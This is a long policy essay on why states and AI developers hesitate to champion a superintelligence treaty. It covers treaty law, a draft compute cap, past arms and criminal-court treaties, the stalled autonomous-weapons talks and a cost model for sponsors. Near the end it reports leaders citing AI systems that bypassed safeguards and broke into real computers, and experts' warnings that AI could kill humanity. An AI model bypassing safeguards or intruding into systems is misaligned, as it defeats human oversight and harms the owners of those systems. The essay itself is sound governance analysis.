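# Obstacles to Winning a State Champion and Private Developers for a Superintelligence Treaty

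## What a treaty coalition is and who can join it

A treaty coalition is the group of states that negotiates a treaty or accepts its obligations. Campaigners want one for superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has also argued for international control. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that the most powerful AI projects would probably need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. By 2026 campaigners were asking for more than inspection. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, urged governments to prohibit the technology, arguing that nobody has a technical method for keeping humans in control of it.

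Sceptics often say that no government will carry the proposal into negotiations, and that the companies building frontier AI, some of them very secretive, will not join a coalition that asks for limits. Both claims depend on what it means to "join", which is quite different for a government, a company and a campaigner.

### How a treaty comes about

Most of the rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Its drafters mostly wrote down customs that already bound states, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains, so much of it also applies to governments that never joined.

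The convention has no article on how talks begin, which is a political matter. Anyone can write a draft treaty, but a government has to put the proposal before other governments and persuade them to spend time on it. A state champion is a government that does this, convenes the talks, and backs them with money and diplomatic standing. If it succeeds, states agree on a negotiating mandate, which is a formal decision to start talks on a legal text. The mandate sets a forum, a scope and usually a deadline. The forum can be an existing international organisation or a conference that states call for the purpose.

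States then negotiate through delegates, who need "full powers", a document from their state authorising them to act for it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can act without one. If someone tries to conclude a treaty without authority, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Talks can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991.

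Adoption fixes the form and content of a treaty's text but does not yet bind any state to it. By default, every state that took part in drafting must agree to adopt the text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

Some treaties, mostly routine bilateral ones, take effect on signature. But when a treaty requires ratification, signing only shows that a state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. The state's only duty after signing is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

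A state consents to a treaty's obligations by ratifying it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass the laws that give the treaty domestic effect. For a treaty about what companies may build, most of the practical work would happen in that period.

The last step is entry into force, on the terms the treaty sets. Multilateral treaties commonly take effect after a fixed number of states ratify them. Some also require ratification by particular kinds of state, which gives those states influence over when the treaty takes effect. If the treaty sets no terms, it takes effect once every negotiating state has agreed to be bound. Other states can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, so a coalition can start small and grow.

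### Why companies are not parties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as an "international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed ...". A party is a state that has consented to be bound by the treaty and for which it is in force, so a company such as OpenAI could not ratify a superintelligence treaty. A second Vienna Convention, of 1986, covers treaties with international organisations, but only intergovernmental ones, so a trade association of AI developers would not qualify either. The 1969 convention does not affect the legal force of agreements with "other subjects of international law", but those agreements fall outside its definition of a treaty.

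A treaty applies to companies through the states that join it. Each of those states must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. The treaty binds a state across its entire territory unless it provides otherwise. So if a treaty obliges a state to stop a certain kind of AI training, that state needs a statute, a regulator and penalties that apply to every developer under its jurisdiction, whether or not the developer consents.

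A treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state expressly accepts them in writing. If a company's home government stays out, the treaty therefore does not restrict what the company does at home.

### Endorsing, declaring and committing

The lightest way to join is to endorse a campaign by publicly backing its demand. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reported on one such text, whose signatories included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the businessman Richard Branson and the former US official Susan Rice. Although it is called a declaration, its signatories were asking others to halt the superintelligence race until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support. More than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement asking the US government to work with other states on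 tools for slowing AI development if necessary, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026). They signed as individuals, so their employers did not join with them.

A diplomatic declaration is a public text in which states or companies set out their aims without taking on legal duties. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", backed by 22 political leaders, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and South Africa. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. As Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the text creates no agency, sets no technical thresholds and is not binding.

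A document's status as a treaty depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. Governments often use the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no obligation, according to the United Nations guide, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty.

A binding commitment is an obligation under treaty, law or contract whose breach has a legal consequence. A state can make one by ratifying a treaty, and a company can make one by signing a contract. Legislation can also impose one on a company.

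Recent statements from developers show how easy it is to confuse the categories. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and added: "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make." In law, this is a company's statement about itself, and no court or regulator could enforce it as it stands. At about the same time, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported. Those requirements would bind Anthropic only if they became law. Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent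 AI* (2026) reasonably put both companies under one headline, but neither had accepted an enforceable limit by making these statements.

### Private, secretive, absent

A "private developer" here is any company, as opposed to a state body, that builds frontier AI, even if its shares trade on a stock exchange. A "secretive developer" is one that publishes little about its models, methods, plans or safety work. A private developer need not be secretive, though people often associate the two. OpenAI, for example, is private but decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, while acknowledging that the figures were competitively sensitive. A covert state project would be secretive but not private.

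A government's absence from a list of supporters should be interpreted with the same care. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the leaders listed behind the September call, Hindustan Times reported, and the text remained open for further names. These governments may not have been asked, may still have been deciding, or may have read the text and refused. Treaty law treats all of these cases alike, since a state that has not consented is a third state whatever its reasons. But a campaigner would need to invite a government that had not been asked, wait or redraft the text for one that was undecided, and find some way to change the interests of one that had refused. Similarly, we can infer little from a developer not having signed something until we know whether anyone asked it to.

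### What a superintelligence treaty would forbid

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built by anything like present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the AI it would prohibit as one capable of planning and successfully carrying out the destruction of humanity. Under Article I, each state party agrees not to develop or deploy such a system, and to prevent anyone within its borders and jurisdiction from doing so.

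Nobody knows in advance which system would cross that line, so the proposed treaty would regulate the steps leading up to it, mainly by capping training compute. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| Training activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| New training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
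| New training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These caps are low by present standards. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first being GPT-4. A developer training a new model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would already be at or over the limit. People could keep using existing models, but the draft would stop developers from making stronger ones well before they reached anything that most people would call superintelligence.

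The remaining articles help enforce the cap. States would have to move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. They would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and would each have a domestic agency enforce those restrictions. Developers would submit the code for any training run in the monitored band to an international technical body, whose staff would get supervised access to the data and could pause the run. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and chip-making capacity that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice.

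None of these terms are settled. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the same compute limits as the MIRI report but puts them under an international agency overseen by a 15-seat council. The MIRI report begins with a council of two, the United States and China. The *Tentative Draft* is offered as an illustration and states that it was not written by policymakers or experts in international law.

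OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is milder, letting developers continue past each capability threshold once they had demonstrated adequate safeguards. Scher and colleagues also foresee lifting their restrictions one day, but they would first stop large training runs and wait, possibly for decades, until the world had good reason to think it safe to resume. "A superintelligence treaty" could mean either, and how much members would give up by joining depends heavily on which.

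### The two claims as arguments

The claim about governments, argument A, runs as follows.

- A1. A binding treaty cannot start until someone performs certain tasks, such as proposing it to governments, securing a negotiating mandate and convening talks.
- A2. Only states can perform those tasks.
- A3. No state has enough reason to perform them before other states do.
- A4. So no state performs them, and the treaty does not start.

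Few people would dispute A1. A2 holds for the formal acts, since campaigners cannot adopt or ratify a treaty, but how far it extends beyond them is disputable. MIRI's researchers wrote a full draft without any government's help, and outsiders can also study verification or lobby ministries. A3 is the most important of the three and the most disputed. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to halt AI development. They also think leaders would act if they understood the danger. MIRI adds that political will can appear quickly, for instance after a near miss or a surge of public support. A smaller state might already have enough reason to begin even if the two leading powers do not. The phrase "before other states do" also implies that one state has to act alone, but Finland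 and Norway launched their September call together.

Argument B concerns developers. The usual short version leaves out a step, supplied here as B3.

- B1. Joining costs a developer freedom and secrecy.
- B2. A developer gains little from joining unless its rivals join too.
- B3. A developer cannot count on its rivals joining.
- B4. So it stays out.

B1 depends on which act of joining is meant. Endorsing a campaign exposes a company to little beyond some embarrassment if it later does the opposite, whereas rules like MIRI's would deprive it of its next model and open its code to inspectors. How much secrecy a treaty requires a company to give up is disputed. On B2 and B3, OpenAI wrote that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs held to comparable standards, and that pausing training of its most capable models in September 2026 had put it at a real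 competitive disadvantage. OpenAI concluded that developers need shared standards, although a sceptic will read its statement as an admission that restraint is bad for business. Amodei's call for legislation can also be read as support for shared standards, because a statute would bind Anthropic's domestic competitors along with Anthropic.

Even if B4 is true, it counts against a treaty only if the treaty needs the developers' agreement. A treaty does not formally need it, because the parties are states. The objection therefore depends on the disputed political premise that governments will not ratify limits their own leading companies oppose.

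## What a state champion does

Premise A1 refers to the tasks without which a treaty cannot start. In practice there are about six: tabling a text or a resolution, hosting and paying for talks, choosing the forum and its voting rule, recruiting a core group of states, setting a deadline, and putting up with pressure from governments that would prefer no treaty. A state champion usually does several of these, but seldom all six alone. Premise A2, that only states can do them, is true of some of the tasks and clearly false of others.

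### Four treaties and how they began

In four treaties of the past few decades, small and medium-sized countries did most of this work.

| Treaty | Opening move | Adoption | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Criminal Court | Trinidad and Tobago's request to the UN, August 1989 | Rome, 17 July 1998: 120 for, 7 against, 21 abstaining | 1 July 2002 |
| Landmine ban | Canada's invitation, 5 October 1996 | Oslo, 18 September 1997, without a vote | 1 March 1999 |
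| Cluster munitions ban | Norway's announcement, November 2006 | Dublin, 30 May 2008, without a vote | 1 August 2010 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Resolution by Austria and five other states, October 2016 | New York, 7 July 2017: 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstaining | 22 January 2021 |

In 1989, Trinidad and Tobago asked the UN General Assembly to put a court for drug traffickers on its agenda. That December, the Assembly referred the question in resolution 44/39 to the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts who draft texts for states. The commission finished a draft statute in 1994. Around the same time, the war in Yugoslavia and the genocide in Rwanda led the Security Council to create two temporary tribunals, and governments became much more interested in a permanent one. A group of "like-minded" states, about sixty of them by 1998, pushed for a court with an independent prosecutor.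 Canada chaired the group, and Italy hosted the final conference. The resulting Rome Statute covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but not drug trafficking, the crime for which Trinidad and Tobago had wanted a court.

Campaigners like this example. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi cites it as proof that non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and smaller states can bring about major treaties, and credits the World Federalist Movement, a campaign group, along with Trinidad and Tobago. However, the NGO coalition for the court formed in 1995, more than five years after Trinidad and Tobago's request and after the General Assembly had set up a committee to discuss the draft. The coalition did a great deal for the court, but states had already begun the process when it joined.

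The campaign against landmines began before it had a state champion. Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and spent four years building support. Meanwhile, states renegotiated the landmine rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which they limit particular weapons by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed on tighter restrictions but no ban. That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, and on the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to return by December 1997 to sign a ban treaty. Nobody had negotiated the treaty yet, and he had not cleared the idea with other governments. Austria supplied a draft, diplomats worked on it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels, and a conference in Oslo finished it about eleven weeks before the signing. In December, 122 states signed in Ottawa, but the United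 States, Russia and China did not.

Norway copied the method ten years later. In November 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area and leave many unexploded. Norway announced that it would hold its own conference. Forty-nine governments came to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 endorsed a declaration promising a treaty by the end of 2008. After further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin.

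Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban went through the General Assembly instead. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and at the last one Austria issued a pledge to work towards prohibition, which 127 states eventually endorsed. In October 2016 Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa proposed a resolution to open negotiations. It passed the Assembly's disarmament committee by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, and the full Assembly in December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks that followed. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the single vote against the finished treaty.

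### Which tasks campaigners can do

An advocacy coalition can draft a treaty, as MIRI's researchers have done, but it cannot formally propose one. A General Assembly resolution needs a member state to sponsor it. The UN Secretary-General can also place items on the agenda, but campaigners cannot, so they need at least one willing delegation. In principle, that delegation could come from a small state, since Trinidad and Tobago had only about 1.2 million people when it asked for an international criminal court.

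Hosting is more open to outsiders. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers and UN officials called there for treaty talks on autonomous weapons, according to the institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). NGOs can also help poorer countries take part. During the criminal court negotiations, the NGO No Peace Without Justice lent lawyers to small delegations, while a UN trust fund paid travel costs for the least developed countries. Treaty law would not stop a philanthropist from paying for a whole conference. But a foreign ministry can easily ignore an NGO's invitation, and a conference cannot adopt anything unless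 governments send delegates.

States choose the forum and the voting rule, and that choice probably matters more than anything else on the list. In a consensus forum, any state can block a text by objecting, whereas states in a majority forum usually seek general agreement first but can vote if they don't reach it. All four treaties came out of conferences that could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. Two of those conferences never held the final vote, but everyone there knew that an objector could be outvoted.

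On the last night of the Rome conference, the United States proposed an amendment that would have limited the International Criminal Court's reach over states outside the treaty. Norway moved that the conference take no action on it, and the motion carried by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have held up the statute until it got its amendment. At the Oslo landmine conference, the United States asked for an exception covering Korea, among other changes, and withdrew its proposals when it could not win enough support.

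Guerreschi designs his own proposal for AI around this problem. He blames the veto for the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. He therefore wants an open assembly that decides by majority vote, modelled on the process that led to the US constitution, with more voting weight at first for richer, more populous and more powerful states. As few as seven varied states would agree on its mandate, and others would join later. Although the design is meant to avoid dependence on the great powers, Guerreschi's NGO still has to recruit those first seven governments before the process can start.

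Advocacy coalitions are best at recruiting states. At Rome, the NGOs published running tallies of where delegations stood, which made it harder for a few loud opponents to appear to be the majority. The landmine campaign had members in dozens of countries who could lobby their own ministries. Unlike campaigners, governments have embassies and ministers who can telephone other ministers. They can also assemble a group that opponents find hard to dismiss as a Western project, such as the core group on cluster munitions, which consisted of Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See.

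A deadline has little force unless somebody has planned what will happen on the day. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted states to conclude a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that in November they agreed to spend two more years on the subject. Axworthy's deadline, by contrast, came with a signing ceremony in his own capital, where any absent government would be conspicuous.

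The last task, absorbing pressure, falls almost entirely on states. Before the 2016 vote on nuclear weapons, the United States sent its NATO allies a memo urging them to vote against negotiations and to stay away from any talks. In July 2003 it suspended military aid to about 35 members of the criminal court, including Trinidad and Tobago, that had not signed agreements shielding Americans from prosecution. Campaigners have no alliance or military aid to lose, so they cannot take this kind of pressure off a government, but they can make it embarrassing to give in. The Netherlands attended the nuclear talks against Washington's wishes because its parliament, after a citizens' petition, had pressed it to go.

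### Autonomous weapons: willing champions, no treaty

A champion is probably not enough to secure a treaty. For more than a decade, states in the CCW have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision about each one, but they have not agreed on a treaty. By the review conference of December 2021, Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister had both called for new law. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported that the conference agreed only to keep talking. Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the United States, and said campaigners now believed that a separate process might be needed, as with landmines and cluster munitions.

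The talks stayed in the same forum. In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and from 2024 led work on a "rolling text", revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

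In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards treaty talks. To reach agreement, the countries accepted a weaker text. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

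In October, seven state champions (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) jointly proposed 25 days of negotiations in Geneva in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. They left the prohibitions themselves to the negotiators (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower version with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The ICRC read it as a call to negotiate.

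By November there was a text to start from, a core group, a chair, a timetable and a very large majority. But the decision lay with the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, where any one of the 128 parties could block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed after that. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". A compromise on Friday afternoon would create a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was,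 since the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached.

Overnight the pro-treaty states kept making concessions. They moved from a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, with a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three the draft contained neither. Delegates had been saying quietly that the Russians were playing a double game, because the head of their delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed him to accept any negotiations.

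The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. The expert group may recommend the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The ICRC's assessment fits the wording better. The decision provides a forum and a timetable, but the parties did not commit to negotiating a legal text, and they will have to reach consensus again on whatever the experts produce.

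It is less clear who was to blame. Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States in his headline. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report on the Guardian's coverage, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegation had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty. It also proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, RBC-Ukraine reported. The cluster munitions treaty took that long, from the first Oslo meeting to the Dublin conference.

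Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were obstacles as well as Russia, because they argued for a non-binding agreement. Germany did so even though its leader had backed the September call for control of frontier AI. Over 100 states wanted new law, and China and Iran were among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

The champions might have won under a different rule. The 163 votes in October amount to well over two thirds of the UN's 193 members, so a General Assembly conference on the nuclear model looks feasible by that count. But voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than ratifying a treaty does, and some of those governments might withdraw their support once the text banned something they were building. The main military powers also take part in the CCW, which helps explain why champions stayed in it so long. A treaty that Russia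 and the United States had accepted would be worth more than one they had ignored, if it were ever agreed.

The General Assembly is an alternative venue. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes it as more flexible than the CCW, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) notes that talks on autonomous weapons had already spread from Geneva to New York in 2025. A government can also create its own venue. The Netherlands started a series of summits on military AI, which met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, and Kenya has offered to host the next, according to Just Security. The Dutch invited all states except Russia. That removes the Russian veto, but the summits have no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so leaving a consensus forum helps only if the new one is set up to produce law.

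Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* reported that after the November conference, Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the result disappointing and promised to keep working on the subject. Løvold concluded that states serious about regulation would have to pursue it elsewhere. Norway had reached the same conclusion about cluster munitions in 2006 and acted on it immediately.

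### How far a champion is necessary

A1 is well supported, since none of the four treaties could have come about unless somebody did these jobs. A2 is right about the legal core of the work, wrong about drafting, and only partly right about hosting and recruitment. The work can also be shared. Trinidad and Tobago, Canada and Italy each did a different part of it for the International Criminal Court, so it is hard to single out one champion.

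International officials can also do some of a state champion's work. The World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty grew out of a proposal by two American academics, Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor, and the organisation's secretariat led much of the work under Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland. Governments still had to authorise the negotiations. This is probably the closest example of a treaty without a state champion, and it depended on an existing organisation with the power to prepare treaties on its subject. No equivalent body exists for superintelligence. The call that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 has government sponsors, but it did not open negotiations.

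A champion is not enough, because other governments have to agree at each stage, and the forum determines how many. Under consensus, a treaty can go no further than the least willing state will accept. Under majority voting, the champions can finish a treaty, but unwilling states can refuse to join, as every nuclear-armed state has done with the nuclear ban. Members can also leave. Swissinfo noted that several countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban, and Finland is one of them.

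Four of the five cases are treaties people remember because they succeeded, which is another reason to be careful with them. Showing from history that champions are necessary would require finding proposals that never had one and checking that they all failed. Such proposals leave few traces, because if no delegation tables a text, there is no resolution or vote to look up, only perhaps a pamphlet and some unanswered letters to foreign ministries. The argument that champions are necessary therefore rests mainly on the law about who may negotiate and adopt a treaty, which is solid but covers only part of a champion's work.

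The same gap makes it hard to tell how much difference a champion makes. Governments may prefer to sponsor proposals that already look likely to succeed. Canada made its offer on landmines after four years of campaigning, with dozens of sympathetic governments already in Ottawa, so some of the credit given to Axworthy may belong to whoever brought those governments there. Autonomous weapons help correct for this bias because champions there have tried for years and failed, but that is one case in an unusually restrictive forum. Better evidence would have to come from foreign ministries, which know what campaigners have asked them to sponsor and why they refused.

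## Why governments hesitate to sponsor a treaty

According to premise A3, no state has enough reason to do a champion's work before other states do. Foreign ministries seldom explain why they turned a campaigner away, so outsiders mostly infer their reasons from what each government stands to gain and lose. Governments' actions in 2026 are easier to establish because they published the texts they signed.

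### One state pays, every state benefits

A treaty that prevented a catastrophe would protect every country, including those that did nothing to secure the treaty. But its sponsor has to spend its diplomats' time, pay conference bills, call in favours and perhaps anger a powerful ally. Economists call this kind of protection a public good because nobody can be excluded from it. They expect too little of a public good to be provided, because everyone would rather leave the task to somebody else.

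Suppose 20 states each value a superintelligence treaty at 100 units, and a state would lose 10 units by sponsoring it. The treaty has an 8% chance of coming about without a sponsor and a 15% chance with one. That increase of 7 percentage points is worth 7 units to each state (7% of 100). A state acting alone would lose 10 units to gain 7, so it doesn't sponsor the treaty, even though sponsorship would leave the 20 states 130 units better off in total (140 gained minus 10 lost).

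If two states split the cost equally, each bears 5 and gains 7, for a net gain of 2. So A3 can be true of every state individually even when two states together have enough reason to begin. More generally, sponsors who split the cost equally come out ahead when the added chance of success, multiplied by the treaty's value to each sponsor, exceeds each sponsor's share of the cost.

If two states share the work, each gains 2, while each of the other 18 gains 7 and contributes nothing, so all 20 would prefer to leave the work to others. Two governments can avoid this problem if each makes its offer conditional on the other's. That is easier for neighbours who already trust each other, such as the Nordic countries, than for 20 states without that trust.

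The other common reasons for hesitating each change a number in the example. These variations are invented too.

| Variation | Gain to each sponsor | Cost to each sponsor | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sponsor | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Two sponsors | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Two sponsors, each losing a further 3 to foreign retaliation | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Two sponsors who think there is a 50% chance that the danger is real | 3.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
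| Two sponsors who add only 2 points to the chance of success, because the great powers stay out | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| One sponsor that values the prestige at 4 | 11 | 10 | +1 |

Adding sponsors can make a treaty worth sponsoring in some of these cases. Three doubtful states would each bear a burden of about 3.3 for a gain of 3.5. Three states facing retaliation would each bear about 6.3 (a third of the original 10, plus the 3 they lose to retaliation) for a gain of 7. But extra sponsors share only the original burden, not the losses from retaliation. If retaliation took 7 or more from each state, sponsoring would be worthwhile only if there were so many sponsors that punishing them all became too burdensome.

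The last row is included because states have sponsored treaties before. Canada called for a landmine ban before anyone had agreed to share the work, and diplomats still call the result the Ottawa treaty. Only the sponsor gets this prestige, so it helps offset the public-good problem, and a government that likes to be seen as a peacemaker may not need a partner.

Nobody knows the real values, and small changes to them reverse the answer, so the example can't prove A3. It does illustrate that A3 depends on quantities, and so may be true for one government and false for another.

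### Dependence on the United States

In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic took them offline on 12 June to comply, although it did not think the security concern behind the order warranted doing so. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how the episode deepened European distrust of American dominance in AI.

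Every foreign ministry could see that the United States was able to cut allies off from its best models at short notice, even though Washington was not punishing anyone's diplomacy. American companies also design most of the advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and the US government already controls exports of those chips. Many of the most likely sponsors rely on the United States for defence too. A cautious official would remember the precedents of the 2003 aid cuts and the 2016 memo to NATO allies on the nuclear ban.

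Dependence can also push a government towards international rules, since these would give it a say in decisions now made in Washington. At the G7 summit in Évian that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France called the directive "strictly nationalist" and made what he described as a forceful plea for access to the models. He urged the democracies to regulate frontier AI together, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

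A government asking the United States to share its best models will find it awkward to campaign for a ban on their successors. Perhaps that is why dependence on the United States seems to lead governments to support common standards more readily than prohibition. Finland and Norway, both NATO members, still launched their call in September, but it imposed nothing on American companies, so it is not evidence of how much American displeasure either government would risk.

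### A stake in the industry

Governments that might sponsor limits on AI are also funding its development. Ahead of its autumn budget, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian language model developer, according to the broadcaster Global News. "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else," Prime Minister Mark Carney had told reporters the month before.

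France and the Netherlands have gone in the same direction. In early December 2026, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, gathered eight European companies in Paris to work on joint AI projects. They were Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Macron said that Europe could win "this race" and wanted to. According to the Greek news site Enikos, the French presidency estimated that the companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to the European economy between 2030 and 2035. Macron also boasted that data centre projects in France had reserved 25 gigawatts of electrical capacity, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025.

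Three weeks earlier both leaders had signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. A country can want both an AI industry and limits on it. How much the investment discourages a government from sponsoring a treaty depends on what the treaty forbids. The compute cap in MIRI's draft is so low that it would probably stop Mistral and Cohere from training competitive new models. A government with money in such a company would be sponsoring a treaty that hurt its own investment. But if a treaty only restricted systems well beyond today's frontier, Airbus could go on using AI to design wings, and European developers might gain, because their American rivals would reach the limit first.

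Competition is therefore a strong reason for governments to avoid one kind of treaty but only a weak reason to avoid another. The most detailed draft is of the first kind, which is a problem for campaigners.

### Doubts about the danger and about the great powers

By September 2026 it was no longer unusual for a head of government to describe frontier AI as dangerous. The leaders who signed that month's call for global AI safeguards cited AI systems that had bypassed safeguards and broken into real computers. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) links this to the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

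People can agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about how dangerous it is. Two weeks before the call, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports both warnings as background to the call. But Christian Djeffal, a law professor at the Technical University of Munich, told Hahn in *Kontrolle mächtiger KI-Modelle* that the issue was secondary effects, for instance on IT security, rather than a dangerous mechanism.

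A minister who believes Hubinger should probably be willing to give up a good deal for a treaty that prohibits superintelligence, while one who believes Djeffal will want incident reports and tests. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave reasons for signing that fit Djeffal's view at least as well as Hubinger's. He wanted to use AI for the country's benefit, and thought its risks called for international safeguards because they cross borders.

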